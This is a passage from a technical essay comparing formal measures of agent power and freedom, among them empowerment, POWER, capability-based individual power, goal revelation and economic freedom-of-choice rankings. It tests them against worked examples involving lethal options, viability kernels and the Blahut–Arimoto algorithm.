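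$$C_g(s)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s \text{ is in } g\\ 0 & \text{if } s \text{ is terminal and not in } g\\ \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[C_g(s')\big] & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A person's capability for a goal g is the probability that they would reach it, discounted for delay. The average over next states s′ uses a model of how the person would behave if they pursued g, which need not be the best possible behaviour. Someone who can't solve a Rubik's cube therefore has a low capability for that goal, even though a solution exists.

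The 2026 paper supports this definition with six axioms. For example, capability must be zero exactly when the person has no chance of reaching the goal, and it must rise when capability at the next step rises. The axioms do not determine the exact formula, and Heitzig and Potham say they chose the simplest one for pragmatic reasons.

Individual power combines the capabilities for all possible goals:

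$$I(s)=\log_2\sum_{g} C_g(s)^{\zeta}$$

A person who can attain any of k goals with certainty and without delay has log₂ k bits. The formula follows from seven axioms in four stages:

1. Four axioms say that the names of the goals don't matter, that more capability means more power, that goals with equal capability in two states don't affect which state ranks higher, and that adding an unreachable goal changes nothing. The score must then be an increasing function of a sum, with one term f(C) for each goal.
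2. The reliability axiom says that moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power. This requires f to be strictly convex, so that it rises faster as C grows.
3. The delay axiom says that multiplying all capabilities by the same factor doesn't change which of two states ranks higher. This leaves powers of C and logarithms. Logarithms and negative powers are undefined at zero, which is the capability for an unreachable goal, so f must be a positive power.
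4. The last axiom says that if a person faces two unrelated situations at once, and each goal combines one goal from each situation, their powers should add up. The capabilities multiply in this case, so the outer function must be a logarithm.

Together, the second and third stages imply that the exponent ζ must be above 1. Suppose a person can reach one goal with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.4, and the probabilities then change to 0.7 and 0.3. If each probability is raised to the power ζ and the results are added, the sum stays at 1 when ζ is 1, rises from 0.52 to 0.58 when ζ is 2, and falls from 1.41 to 1.38 when ζ is ½. The reliability axiom requires the sum to rise.

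Heitzig and Potham motivate the axiom by comparing a choice between two certain outcomes with a choice between two coin tosses. Each toss has two possible outcomes, different from those of the other toss, so the agent can reach any one of four outcomes with probability ½. At an exponent of 1, both choices are worth 1 bit. At an exponent of 2, the choice between certain outcomes is still worth 1 bit, but the choice between coin tosses is worth 0.

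Three goals that a person can reach with certainty are worth log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. If the person can reach each with a probability of only 0.9, the goals are worth log₂(3 × 0.9²), or 1.28 bits, when the exponent on the probability is 2, and 1.43 bits when it is 1.

The axioms require only that the exponent ζ be greater than 1. Heitzig and Potham recommend 2, partly because of a symmetry. If one of k outcomes occurs at random whatever the person does, the score is (1 − ζ) log₂ k, which at ζ = 2 is the negative of the score for full control. They interpret this as nature having all the power. The argument is weak, because another of their axioms rules out negative scores by putting every state, including the current one, in some goal.

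Using a model of real behaviour also means that more options can reduce power. Suppose a person chooses the option they intend ten times as often as any one alternative. If only the options count as goals and the exponent is 2, a menu of three options gives 1.06 bits of power, nine options give 1.47, and 100 give −0.25. Heitzig and Potham conclude that an AI system using their measure would avoid overwhelming people with choices.

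### Do people prefer reliable control?

Psychologists have tested a measure with a very similar structure. Modirshanechi, Dayan and Schulz (2025), in *Testing an Integrative Framework for the Sense of Control*, define control as readiness to collect rewards that have not yet been announced. For each possible next state, they take the highest probability of reaching it with any single action. They adjust these probabilities with a parameter ℓ and combine them. Values of ℓ above 1 emphasise states the person can reach with certainty, and values below 1 emphasise states the person might reach.

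In a test of the measure, 71 people played a game with virtual rooms that differed in how many actions were available and how predictable the results were. A gold coin would appear at random in one of the cells around the edge of a three-by-three room, and the experimenter would then take the best available action to collect it. On each of 132 trials, participants saw two rooms and chose the one they would rather be in, before knowing where the coin would appear.

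The measure best explained the choices of 50 participants and predicted more than 80 percent of their decisions. A simple count of actions best explained the choices of 17 others. About two thirds of the 50 preferred possible reachability (ℓ below 1), and a third preferred certainty.

Most of these participants therefore violated the reliability axiom. They also didn't maximise their expected gold, which would have required an ℓ of exactly 1. Heitzig and Potham chose the axiom to make an AI system reduce uncertainty for people, not to describe what people feel, so these results don't show that it is wrong. But a designer can't defend an exponent of 2 by saying it matches the ordinary sense of being in control. The game also had low stakes and no fatal outcomes, and someone who likes having many possible ways to win a coin may want much more certainty about staying alive.

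### Goals reached on the way to destruction

Individual power avoids the problem of irrelevant options only if the list of goals leaves those options out. Under the 2026 paper's coverage axiom, the list can't omit deaths, because every state must belong to at least one goal and being dead is a state. If each kind of death is a separate goal, Room A again has eight attainable goals and scores 3 bits without discounting. If all the deaths belong to one goal, Room A scores 1 bit.

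A dead person scores 0 bits if the dead state belongs to a single goal, and more if it belongs to several. Suppose four possible goals are that the lights are off, the door is shut, the house is quiet and the forest outside is standing. If all four hold when the person dies, the score is 2 bits, even though a dead person can't influence any of them.

Coverage can't simply be dropped, because the proof relies on at least one capability being above zero. Heitzig and Potham note that the delay axiom would otherwise force the score to be zero everywhere.

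Another problem is that the recursion stops as soon as the person attains the goal, so it ignores what happens next. A room might have three levers, each of which rings a different bell and then makes the floor collapse. Each bell is a goal that the person can attain with certainty, so the three bells are worth as much as the three positions in Room B. The score at any one moment ignores early death. Heitzig and Potham account for it at a later stage, by having the AI system's objective add up power over time.

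A natural fix is to count a goal only if the agent reaches it inside the viability kernel, the set of states from which it can still avoid destruction. To do this, the designer removes all states outside the kernel from every goal. The table shows the results for the rowing boat above the waterfall, with each state as a separate goal, a crew that makes no mistakes, γ = 0.9 and an exponent of 2.

| State | All states count as goals (bits) | Only viable states count (bits) |
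|---|---|---|
| Harbour | 1.95 | 1.30 |
| Calm water | 2.12 | 1.39 |
| Current | 1.64 | 0 |
| Rapids | 1.39 | −∞ |
| Brink | 0.86 | −∞ |
| Over the falls | 0 | −∞ |

In the original version, a crew in the rapids scores 1.39 bits because it can still reach the rapids, the brink and the falls. After the repair, that crew has no attainable goals, and a crew in the current has only one, staying where it is. When nothing is random, the repair also rules out dangerous detours, since no route leads from a doomed state back to a viable one.

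Calm water scores higher than the harbour in both columns, whereas the harbour scored highest on path entropy. From calm water, the crew can reach either the harbour or the current in one step. Individual power measures each goal separately, regardless of what the crew gives up by reaching it. The current therefore counts as a full goal, even though a crew that drifts into it can never reach the harbour again.

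The repair gives doomed states a score of minus infinity, the limit of the logarithm as its argument approaches zero. This is harmless when ranking states, but in an objective that combines many people's scores, one doomed person could outweigh everything else. The 2025 paper avoids infinite values by requiring every possible trajectory to fulfil some goal. One solution is to apply the axioms only within the kernel, where every state belongs to a viable goal, and choose a finite minimum score for all other states. The axioms don't determine that minimum.

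Some goals are also worth dying for. If a firefighter can get a child out of a burning building only by staying inside, the repaired measure does not count the firefighter's ability to save the child. A designer could make exceptions, but would then have to decide which fatal goals are reasonable.

Here is how the measures in this section score the rooms, with no mistakes and no discounting for individual power:

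| Measure | Room A, one kind of death | Room A, seven kinds | Room B |
|---|---|---|---|
| POWER, independent uniform rewards | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| POWER, with a reward of 0 for death | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Individual power, every outcome a goal | 1 bit | 3 bits | 1.58 bits |
| Individual power, viable goals only | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1.58 bits |

Individual power can account for mistakes, so the repaired version, unlike channel capacity, can also lower a room's score for its traps. Suppose again that one action in five is replaced by a random one. In Room B, the agent reaches its intended position on the first try with probability 0.87. With an exponent of 2 and a single step, the room scores 1.17 bits. Adding the trapdoor lowers the probability to 0.85 and the score to 1.12 bits. Room A scores −0.56 bits because the agent can't rely even on its one safe action.

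Heitzig and Potham recognise that the list of goals can distort the score, since some goals come in many more variations than others. They suggest making every state a goal instead, so that nobody has to choose a list. For the two rooms, this removes the protection that goals were supposed to provide, because each of the seven deaths counts as a separate goal again, and so does every arrangement of the desert sand. Their 2025 paper rejected single-state goals as too specific for complex environments, partly because the score would change when the modeller described the world in more detail.

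When every action carries some risk, the kernel may be empty, so a different repair is needed. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* extends individual power to goals about a whole trajectory, such as never entering a certain room. A designer could use this to make survival part of every goal, for example by requiring the agent to reach a certain position and still be alive at step 5. The number of steps must be large enough to expose slow dangers, since a crew in the rapids can survive one more step.

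With the falling rock, an agent in Room B has a 59 percent chance of surviving five steps, so its three goals are worth 0.06 bits at an exponent of 2. At this exponent, halving the chance of survival lowers the value by 2 bits. Having four times as many goals would make up for that loss, so enough goals can offset any risk short of certain death.

### From attaining goals to revealing them

In the same paper, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig connect individual power to empowerment through a third quantity, goal revelation. Suppose a person has one of N goals, all equally likely, and an observer sees only the trajectory, the sequence of states that follows. Goal revelation is the mutual information between the goal G and the trajectory ξ, so it measures how much the observer learns about what the person was trying to do. Their main theorem is

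$$B(s)\;\le\; I(G;\xi\,|\,s)\;\le\; I(A\to\xi\,|\,s)\;\le\; E(s)$$

E(s) is empowerment over whole trajectories. I(A→ξ) is directed information, which adds up what the person's actions reveal about each next state beyond what earlier states revealed. Empowerment is at least as large as directed information because it is the maximum directed information over all ways of acting, including the person's own. Directed information is at least as large as goal revelation because a goal can affect the world only through the person's actions.

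The lower bound B comes from individual power. If no trajectory fulfils two goals, an observer can guess that the person was pursuing whichever goal was fulfilled. This guess is right with probability at least 2^I/N, where I is the individual power. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how uncertain the observer can remain when wrong guesses are rare. If e = 1 − 2^I/N is the largest possible error rate, then

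$$B=\log_2 N-h(e)-e\log_2(N-1)$$

where h(e) is the entropy of an event with probability e. If the guess may be no better than random, the bound is zero.

Suppose an agent outside Room B chooses one of the three positions to enter, and a falling rock kills it on the way with probability 0.1. With an exponent of 2, individual power is 1.28 bits and the bound B is 0.69 bits. Goal revelation, directed information and empowerment are all 1.43 bits. With an exponent of 1, the bound rises to 1.02 bits. The higher exponent gives a weaker guarantee because squaring reduces a 90 percent chance of success to 81 percent.

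The inequalities don't hold in reverse. In the paper's first counterexample, an assistant chooses whether a person can enter four rooms or flip seven switches. The rooms are the person's only possible goals, and the switches serve none of them. Over three steps, the switches provide 9 bits of empowerment and the rooms 3.70, so an assistant that maximises empowerment enables the switches and blocks every goal. Goal revelation is 0 bits with the switches and 2 bits with the rooms. The example puts numbers on the argument about desert sand, and the gap in empowerment grows without limit as the designer adds switches or steps.

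Lethal actions can take the place of the switches. In Room A with seven kinds of death, if staying alive is the only possible goal, an observer can learn nothing about the person's goal from the trajectory, yet empowerment over one step is 3 bits.

The second counterexample shows that a person can reveal a goal without attaining it. Suppose a device has two buttons, each for a different goal, and works 90 percent of the time. If someone swaps the wires, each button brings about the wrong goal just as often. An observer who knows the wiring learns 0.9 bits about the person's goal either way. But the swap reduces the person's chance of getting what they want from 90 percent to zero, and B from 0.53 bits to zero. An assistant that maximised goal revelation would rate the two devices equally.

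The first bound doesn't cover overlapping goals, such as being outdoors and being in the garden. For these, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove another bound that compares how often people fulfil the goal they are pursuing with how often they would fulfil a randomly chosen one. For example, goal revelation is at least 1.37 bits if there are eight goals, an average trajectory fulfils two of them, and people fulfil their own goal 90 percent of the time. The bound is also positive if people fulfil their own goal less often than a randomly chosen one, so a high value doesn't necessarily mean that people usually fulfil their goals.

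The researchers simulated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each to see how close the three quantities are when the environment isn't designed to separate them. In every state, a person had eight actions, each leading to one of five outcomes with random probabilities, and each outcome was a possible goal. The inequalities held in all 50,000 states, as the theorem requires. On average, empowerment was 0.585 bits, goal revelation was 0.497 and the lower bound was 0.274.

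The best state in an environment often depended on which quantity was used. The same state had the highest empowerment and the highest goal revelation 58 percent of the time, and the highest goal revelation and the highest lower bound 42 percent of the time. The differences in ranking were usually small. On average, the state with the highest lower bound ranked above 96 percent of states on goal revelation. Agreement was weaker in environments with more actions and outcomes.

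These simulations favour agreement, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues acknowledge, because every outcome was a goal and no device was miswired. They also had no fatal outcomes. If some of the five outcomes had been deaths that nobody wanted, empowerment would still have counted them, but individual power over the remaining goals would not have.

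## Checking a measure against formal requirements

A measure that ranks the two rooms correctly may still give the wrong result for a third. A designer can guard against this by listing the requirements any acceptable measure must meet and then finding out which measures meet them. Economists who study freedom of choice have worked this way since 1990, mostly with simple menus of options that involve no time, risk or death.

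### Why counting looked unavoidable

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, asked how to rank menus by the freedom they offer, whatever the person ends up choosing. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, restates their three axioms, which in plain words are:

1. All menus with a single option offer the same freedom, since none of them offers a choice.
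2. A menu of two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
3. Adding the same new option to two menus, or removing a shared option from both, doesn't change how they rank.

The only ranking that satisfies all three axioms ranks menus by their number of options. Given four options a, b, c and d, {a} ties with {b} by the first axiom, so {a, c} ties with {b, c} by the third. Likewise, {c} ties with {d}, so {b, c} ties with {b, d}, and therefore {a, c} ties with {b, d}. Repeating the argument shows that any two menus of equal size tie. The second axiom ranks two options above one, and the third extends this to three above two and so on.

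If we treat the outcomes in each room as a menu and count them, Room A, with seven deaths and one survival, offers more freedom than Room B, with three positions. Pattanaik and Xu themselves called counting a "naive principle".

Foster shows that the result depends mostly on the first axiom. If we weaken the second axiom to require only that an extra option not reduce freedom, and apply the third only to adding options, the ranking must still count options up to some cap and ignore the rest. The two rooms tie if the cap is three or less, and Room A ranks higher if the cap is larger, so Room B never ranks above Room A. Foster takes the theorem to show how little anyone can say about freedom when the options are indistinguishable. Klyubin and colleagues willingly accepted that limitation when they made empowerment independent of what actions and states mean.

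The axioms also assume that people control their choices completely. Foster credits Walter Bossert with pointing out that they leave no chance of someone carrying out a bad option by accident. *Automated Search for Impossibility Theorems in Social Choice Theory* (2014) explains that the right ranking depends on who picks from the menu. If chance picks, someone who prefers x to y should prefer x alone to a menu of both. Foster adds that if a mortal enemy picks, only the worst option matters. An agent in Room A would survive one time in eight if chance picked its action and never if an enemy did, while in Room B it would survive either way. The chance case partly applies to an agent that sometimes makes mistakes.

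### Sen's objection and the replies

Amartya Sen objected that counting options gives three terrible options the same score as three wonderful ones. Costella (2023), in *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings*, credits him with starting a large body of work that uses people's preferences to measure how much an option adds to their freedom.

The simplest such ranking compares only the best option on each menu. If staying alive in Room A is as good as any position in Room B, the rooms tie, and the freedom to move around Room B makes no difference. Foster describes three rankings that also use the number of options. The first compares the best options and uses the number of options to break ties. The second compares the number of options and uses the best options to break ties. The third ranks one menu above another only if it does at least as well on both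 criteria and better on one. All three rank Room A above Room B, because the best options tie and Room A has more options.

Jones and Sugden proposed in 1982 that an option should count only if a reasonable person might choose it, and Pattanaik and Xu took up the idea in 1998. No reasonable person would choose any of the deaths in Room A over staying alive, so Room A has one option that counts. Room B has three if reasonable people could disagree about which position is best.

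Clemens Puppe's 1996 version doesn't specify where the judgement comes from. In this version, an option is essential to a menu if deleting it would reduce the freedom the menu offers. In *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, Puppe and Xu compare two menus by merging them and finding the essential options in the merged menu. The menu that contains more of these offers more freedom. Merging the menus for the two rooms gives eleven outcomes. If reasonable people would never choose death but might choose any outcome in which the agent survives, four of the eleven are essential. Room B contains three of them and Room A contains one.

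This rule can produce a cyclic ranking. Suppose three slow buses are worth having unless there is a train, which makes them pointless, while two bicycles are always worth having. The buses beat the bicycles three to two, the bicycles beat the train two to one, and the train beats the buses one to zero. No numerical score can represent this ranking. The cycle arises because the buses count in some comparisons but not others, so a designer who excludes deaths from every menu avoids it.

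Puppe and Xu give another example in which an option is essential only if it is at least as good as some status quo. If no option on the menu is that good, every option is essential. With survival as the status quo, Room A has one essential option. But if two rooms contain only deaths, the one with more kinds of death ranks higher.

Critics of reasonable preferences object that people disagree about what is reasonable. A ranking could use a person's actual preferences instead, but these may adapt to whatever is available. Costella gives the example of Bob, who wants to be a doctor until the government bans medical training, and then comes to prefer farming. A ranking based on his new preferences implies that the ban did not reduce his freedom. Costella argues that actual preferences can still be used if the ranking uses them to judge whether an option lets a person express who they are. Most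 deaths are easier to judge, since few people would call them reasonable choices, although the firefighter who stays in the burning building is an exception.

Near-duplicates cause a separate problem. According to *Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* (2025), Pattanaik and Xu themselves worried that counting would raise a menu's score for adding an option that hardly differs from one already on it. The paper still counts outcomes, but only those that differ in ways relevant to the agent. The same kind of question arises in deciding whether to count the deaths in Room A as seven options or one.

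### Options kept for later

Someone who doesn't value freedom for its own sake may still want a larger menu, because they don't yet know what they will want. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who will choose from a menu later and rate it at least as highly as any smaller menu it contains. Such a person may prefer a menu of fish and steak to either dish alone. Sadowski, an economist at Duke University, writes Kreps's representation of these preferences as

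$$V(A)=\sum_{s}\mu(s)\,\max_{x\in A}u_s(x)$$

Here s is a taste the person might turn out to have, μ(s) is its weight, and u_s(x) is the value of option x to someone with that taste. The person will pick the best option for whichever taste they have, and the menu's value is the sum of those best options' values, each weighted by μ(s).

Suppose an agent is equally likely to want each of the three positions in Room B. The position it wants is worth 1, any other living outcome is worth 0.5, and death is worth 0. Room B is then worth 1. If Room A's one living outcome is equivalent to one of those positions, Room A is worth 0.67, with or without its seven deaths, because an option that is never the best adds no value.

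POWER has this form, with reward functions in place of tastes. Fatal options add to POWER because many of its reward functions rank death first. Foster notes a similar problem with an average that Kenneth Arrow proposed for menus, since that average can reduce to counting the options if every ordering of them is equally likely. POWER with independent uniform rewards likewise depends only on the number of final outcomes.

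Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and also Claude Henry, studied irreversible choices in 1974. The OECD describes their concept of quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It arises only if the future is uncertain, the action is irreversible and the decision-maker can learn more by waiting.

Suppose a town can flood a valley to make a reservoir that earns 5 in each of two periods. The untouched valley is worth 2 in the first period. In the second, it is worth 12 if a plant that grows there turns out to have medical uses and 0 if not, and the two outcomes are equally likely.

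| Plan | First period | Second period, on average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood now | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Wait, but learn nothing | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Wait, and learn about the plant | 2 | 8.5 | 10.5 |

If the town learns nothing, it keeps the valley in the second period, since 6 is more than 5. If it learns about the plant, it keeps the valley when it is worth 12 and floods it otherwise, for an average of 8.5. The quasi-option value is the difference between 8.5 and 6, which is 2.5, and it makes waiting the better plan.

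The town gains only 0.5 overall from waiting and learning, because it could have had 10 by flooding at once. *What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) distinguishes quasi-option value from the option value that investors use. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann 1989) distinguishes quasi-option value from the value of information in the decision as a whole.

Dying is the most extreme irreversible choice, because a dead agent can't use anything it learns. But an irreversible option can still be worth having. If the town could never flood the valley, its total would fall from 10.5 to 8, because it wants the reservoir in half of the possible futures. A lethal action adds nothing only if the agent would not want to take it in any possible future.

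### Six requirements

For an agent that has no reason to die, these arguments and the faults in the earlier measures suggest six requirements:

1. Adding a lethal action doesn't raise the score.
2. Splitting death into several kinds changes nothing.
3. A higher chance of surviving an option never lowers the score.
4. Destruction scores lowest, though a living state may tie with it.
5. Adding a distinct option that the agent survives raises the score.
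6. The ranking doesn't depend on where the scale has its zero, so adding the same amount to every reward, or to the score for every step of life, leaves the order unchanged.

Under the first requirement, adding a lethal action may lower the score, because an agent that makes mistakes is worse off when it could take that action by accident.

Strict monotonicity, the principle that every extra option raises the score, contradicts the first requirement. It implies that adding a lethal action to any menu raises the score, while the first requirement implies that it doesn't. Pattanaik and Xu's second axiom applies the principle only to menus of one option, but it still contradicts the first requirement because it ranks "stay or die" above "stay".

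Giving up strict monotonicity doesn't help if menus of equal size still tie. By the first requirement, "stay or die" scores no higher than "stay". "Left or right" ties with "stay or die", and "left" ties with "stay", so "left or right" scores no higher than "left", which violates the fifth requirement. The designer therefore has to give the measure some information about which outcomes are deaths.

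### How the measures compare

The table shows whether the main measures so far meet the requirements. Room A has seven kinds of death, the agent makes no mistakes, and a dead agent's only action is to stay dead. The two totals over time use γ = 0.9, and the survival-weighted total assumes random actions.

| Measure | Room A | Room B | Requirements it fails, and why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actions | 8 | 3 | 1: every action counts, lethal or not |
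| One-step empowerment | 3 bits | 1.58 bits | 1, 2 and 3: each death is a separate outcome |
| Number of viable actions, Λ | 1 | 3 | None |
| Empowerment over viable actions | 0 bits | 1.58 bits | None |
| Survival-weighted choice | 3.4 bits | 15.8 bits | 1: a choice earns credit even if it kills. 5: random actions can lead to a poor room. 6: a longer life collects any added amount more often |
| Path entropy of actions | 3.23 nats | 10.99 nats | 1: each lethal action adds 1 to the sum. 6: a longer life collects any added amount more often |
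| POWER | 0.89 | 0.75 | 1, 2 and 3: many reward functions rank a death first |
| POWER, reward of 0 for death | 0.50 | 0.75 | 6: death stays at 0 when the other rewards move |
| Individual power, every outcome a goal | 3 bits | 1.58 bits | 1, 2 and 3: each death is a goal |
| Individual power, viable goals only | 0 bits | 1.58 bits | None |

Empowerment, POWER and individual power can all fail the third requirement, even though it may seem obvious. Suppose a room has one safe action, which keeps the agent in place, and one lethal action. If someone makes the lethal action harmless, so that it also keeps the agent in place, the agent's empowerment falls from 1 bit to 0, its POWER falls from 2/3 to 1/2, and its individual power falls from 1 bit to 0 if every outcome is a goal. If the second action instead kills half the time, empowerment still falls, to 0.32 bits.

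The survival-weighted total fails the fifth requirement because it assumes the agent acts at random. If we add a safe door from Room B to a cell with only one action, the agent soon wanders through it, and the room's total falls from 15.8 bits to 6.2. Path entropy rises slightly, because the best policy rarely uses the door.

Under the sixth requirement, subtracting 3 nats for each step of life changes path entropy to −1.0 for Room A and −19 for Room B, which reverses their order. A defender can reply that path entropy has a natural zero, because a step whose outcome is certain must add nothing if gains are to sum across steps. This defence does not apply to POWER with a reward of 0 for death. If living rewards range from −1 to 0 instead of 0 to 1, Room A scores 0, because the agent can choose to die and receive 0, and Room B scores −0.25. A designer can fix this by giving death the lowest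 reward in the range, whatever the range is.

The three measures that pass every requirement all use the viability kernel, which distinguishes deaths from other outcomes. A measure that passes can still have flaws. Useless buttons still raise Λ, and empowerment over viable actions still counts harmless switches that nobody wants to flip. If the kernel is strict, both of these measures also ignore any action that isn't perfectly safe, so they pass the third requirement only because it allows a score to stay the same.

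Individual power over viable goals avoids these faults if the list of goals is sensible, but its logarithm gives dead and doomed agents a score of minus infinity. If the designer changes that score to 0, some living agents score below them, such as the one in Room A that makes a mistake one time in five.

### Testing one candidate

Dropping the logarithm gives a simpler candidate. It adds up, over all goals inside the viability kernel K, the chance of attaining each one raised to an exponent:

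$$S(s)=\sum_{g\subseteq K}C_g(s)^{\zeta}$$

As before, C_g(s) is the chance of reaching goal g from state s, discounted for delay, and ζ is the exponent. The sum covers the goals the designer has listed. If each outcome the agent survives counts as a goal, Room A scores 1, Room B scores 3 and a dead agent scores 0. If one action in five is random and ζ is 2, Room A scores 0.68 and Room B scores 2.25. Adding a trapdoor to Room B lowers its score to 2.17.

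Foster suggests a similar sum for menus to which options can belong to a degree between 0 and 1. He conjectures, without proving it, that versions of Pattanaik and Xu's axioms would lead to adding up some increasing function of these degrees. The candidate measure has this form if we treat the chance of attaining a goal as its degree of membership.

For an agent that makes no mistakes, the candidate meets all six requirements:

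1. A lethal action leads to no viable goal, so it adds nothing.
2. Deaths belong to no goal, so their number doesn't matter.
3. A better chance of survival can only raise the chance of reaching a goal.
4. The sum is never negative, and it is zero at death.
5. A new surviving outcome adds a positive term, provided that it is on the list of goals.
6. Adding a constant to the score of every state doesn't change the order. If a designer adds the scores up over time, a constant for each step of life could change it, but zero has a fixed meaning here, which is that the agent can't attain any goal.

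Because people make mistakes, the candidate can fail two of the requirements. Heitzig and Potham model a person who chooses better actions more often, with a parameter β that sets how strongly they favor those actions. Suppose someone can reach a goal by a safe path that always works or by a shortcut that either works or kills them. With β = 5 and a shortcut that is always fatal, they take the shortcut 0.7 percent of the time and reach the goal 99.3 percent of the time. If the shortcut is fatal only half the time, they take it 7.6 percent of the time, and their chance of reaching the goal falls to 96.2 percent. Making the shortcut safer lowers the score because the person takes it more often, which violates the third requirement.

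The measure fails the fifth requirement when menus are long. Heitzig and Potham calculate that the best number of options is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), which is nine for the person whose menus were scored in the previous section. Any option beyond that lowers the score. The measure could be at fault, or the requirement could be wrong for people who are overwhelmed by long menus.

The requirements also do not fix the exponent. Suppose each of Room A's lethal actions instead had a 10 percent chance of leading to a different safe place. Room A would need more than 20 such actions to outscore Room B at an exponent of 1, more than 200 at an exponent of 2, and more than 20,000 at an exponent of 4. A high exponent makes it harder for many actions that will probably kill the agent to outscore a few safe ones. But over a single step it also penalises harmless uncertainty, because it treats a failure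 that only wastes a turn the same as one that kills the agent. Heitzig and Potham relate their measure to a form of empowerment that subtracts ζ − 1 bits for every bit of uncertainty about an action's result, which is one bit at an exponent of 2.

Choosing the list of goals also takes judgement. The candidate measure is unaffected when death is divided into several kinds, but its score changes when the states in which the agent is alive are divided. If the modeller divides each position in Room B into a left and a right half that the agent can choose between, the room's score doubles from 3 to 6. The six requirements don't settle whether the halves differ in a way that matters to the agent, so someone has to decide.

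Using the kernel requires choosing a failure set and, if no action is perfectly safe, a confidence level and a time horizon. The kernel also gives the same score to a doomed crew still in the rapids and a crew that has already gone over the falls, even though the first crew may still have time to send a message home.

For the rowing boat, with γ = 0.9 and an exponent of 2, the harbour scores 2.47, the calm water 2.62 and the current 1. Individual power ranks them in the same order, because neither measure subtracts anything for what the crew gives up by drifting into the current. Quasi-option value measures such losses, but to calculate it the designer must estimate how likely the crew are to learn something that would make them want to go back.

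## Estimating a measure and testing it on agents

A designer who knows every transition probability in a small model can calculate a score exactly. For empowerment over viable actions, one of the measures that met all six requirements, the calculation has four stages:

1. List the states and actions, with the probability of each next state.
2. Mark the destroyed states.
3. Find the viability kernel with the deletion procedure.
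4. From each state in the kernel, list the action sequences that are certain to keep the agent inside it, and calculate the channel capacity from those sequences to the final state.

In a deterministic model, the last stage only requires counting the distinct final states. If actions have random results, the designer must also find the distribution over sequences that carries the most information. The standard method is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto published separately in 1972.

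### The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm

The algorithm starts with a guess about how often to use each sequence and improves it in rounds:

1. Give every sequence a the same probability p(a).
2. Calculate q(s′), the overall probability of each final state s′ under the current guess.
3. Calculate D(a), which measures how far the results of each sequence differ from that overall pattern.
4. Multiply each p(a) by 2 to the power D(a), divide by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1, and return to step 2.

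The formula for step 3 is

$$D(a)=\sum_{s'}p(s'|a)\,\log_2\frac{p(s'|a)}{q(s')}$$

Sequences with distinctive results gain probability in each round. The capacity is at least the logarithm of the total in step 4 and at most the largest D(a), so the designer can stop once the two bounds are close enough.

Suppose a room has two safe levers. The first leaves the agent where it is, and the second moves it across the room half the time. If the initial guess gives the levers equal probabilities, the agent stays put 75 percent of the time, D is 0.415 for the first lever and 0.208 for the second, and the capacity lies between 0.315 and 0.415 bits. The first round raises the first lever's probability to 53.6 percent. Over further rounds, this probability converges to 60 percent, where D is 0.322 for both levers and the capacity is therefore 0.322 bits.

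The result would be the same if the second lever killed the agent half the time, so the designer has to remove lethal and risky actions before running the algorithm.

Fixed sequences cause a further problem when survival depends on reacting. Suppose a bridge tilts left or right at random at each step, and the agent must step to the higher side. An agent that watches the bridge can survive forever, but no sequence chosen in advance guarantees survival, so the list in the fourth stage is empty. The designer can list policies instead, but there are far more policies than sequences. With three actions and ten possible sensor readings, there are 59,049 deterministic rules for choosing a single action.

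The number of sequences also grows exponentially with the horizon. With 17 actions, there are 1.4 million sequences of five steps and about two trillion of ten. Finding the kernel takes much less computation over long horizons, because each round checks every action in every state once and the number of rounds can't exceed the number of states. The amount of computation depends mainly on how many variables describe a state. If each variable has 100 possible values, three variables give a million states and six give a trillion.

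### Choosing the horizon

Suppose a third room, Room C, has four positions and a slow gas leak. The door locks behind the agent, and the gas kills it at step 5. Over three steps, Room C's empowerment is 2 bits and Room B's is 1.58, so an agent guided by a three-step measure enters Room C. Over five steps, every action sequence in Room C leads to the same dead state, so its empowerment is 0.

A short horizon does less harm if the agent can still escape once the danger affects the score. If the door stayed unlocked and was one step away, the three-step score would start to reflect the gas after two steps, in time for the agent to leave. The horizon therefore has to cover the time between the agent's last chance to escape and its death.

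But a very long horizon makes empowerment less informative. On a five-by-five grid with walls around it, an agent that can move in four directions or stand still can reach any cell from any other within eight steps. Eight-step empowerment is therefore log₂ 25, or 4.64 bits, in every cell, and is no longer higher in the middle than in the corners.

A long horizon makes sense for survival and a short one for counting options. If the state includes the time since the leak began, the deletion procedure removes the entrance to Room C in its fifth round. The designer can then calculate three-step empowerment in the remaining states. Stopping the deletion after three rounds would leave the entrance in the kernel and bring the problem back.

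### Companions and opponents in a dungeon game

Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton (2016), in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, tested a two-step lookahead on a computer-controlled non-player character (NPC) that accompanies a player through a dungeon with armed enemies. The NPC chooses the action with the highest weighted sum of the player's empowerment (weight 0.5), its own empowerment (0.2), and its influence on what the player will perceive (0.3).

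A dead player has zero empowerment, so the companion kills an enemy that is about to kill the player. But it protects the player only if it looks ahead more steps than the player has health points left. In many games, a character with one health point moves and shoots as well as a healthy one, so an injury doesn't affect empowerment until the player could die within those steps.

The researchers solved this by making injured characters less reliable. A character with h of its maximum H health points succeeds in an action with probability h/H, and otherwise the action has no effect. Under this rule, a character in the open that can move in four directions or stand still has a one-step empowerment of 2.32 bits at its maximum of four health points, 1.53 bits at three, 1 bit at two and 0.5 bits at one. With this change, the companion protected the player from injury as well as death, even with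 a short lookahead.

The change works because control now declines before death, which is also why empowerment kept the simulated bicycle upright. The change would not help in Room A, where an agent in perfect health can die in a single step.

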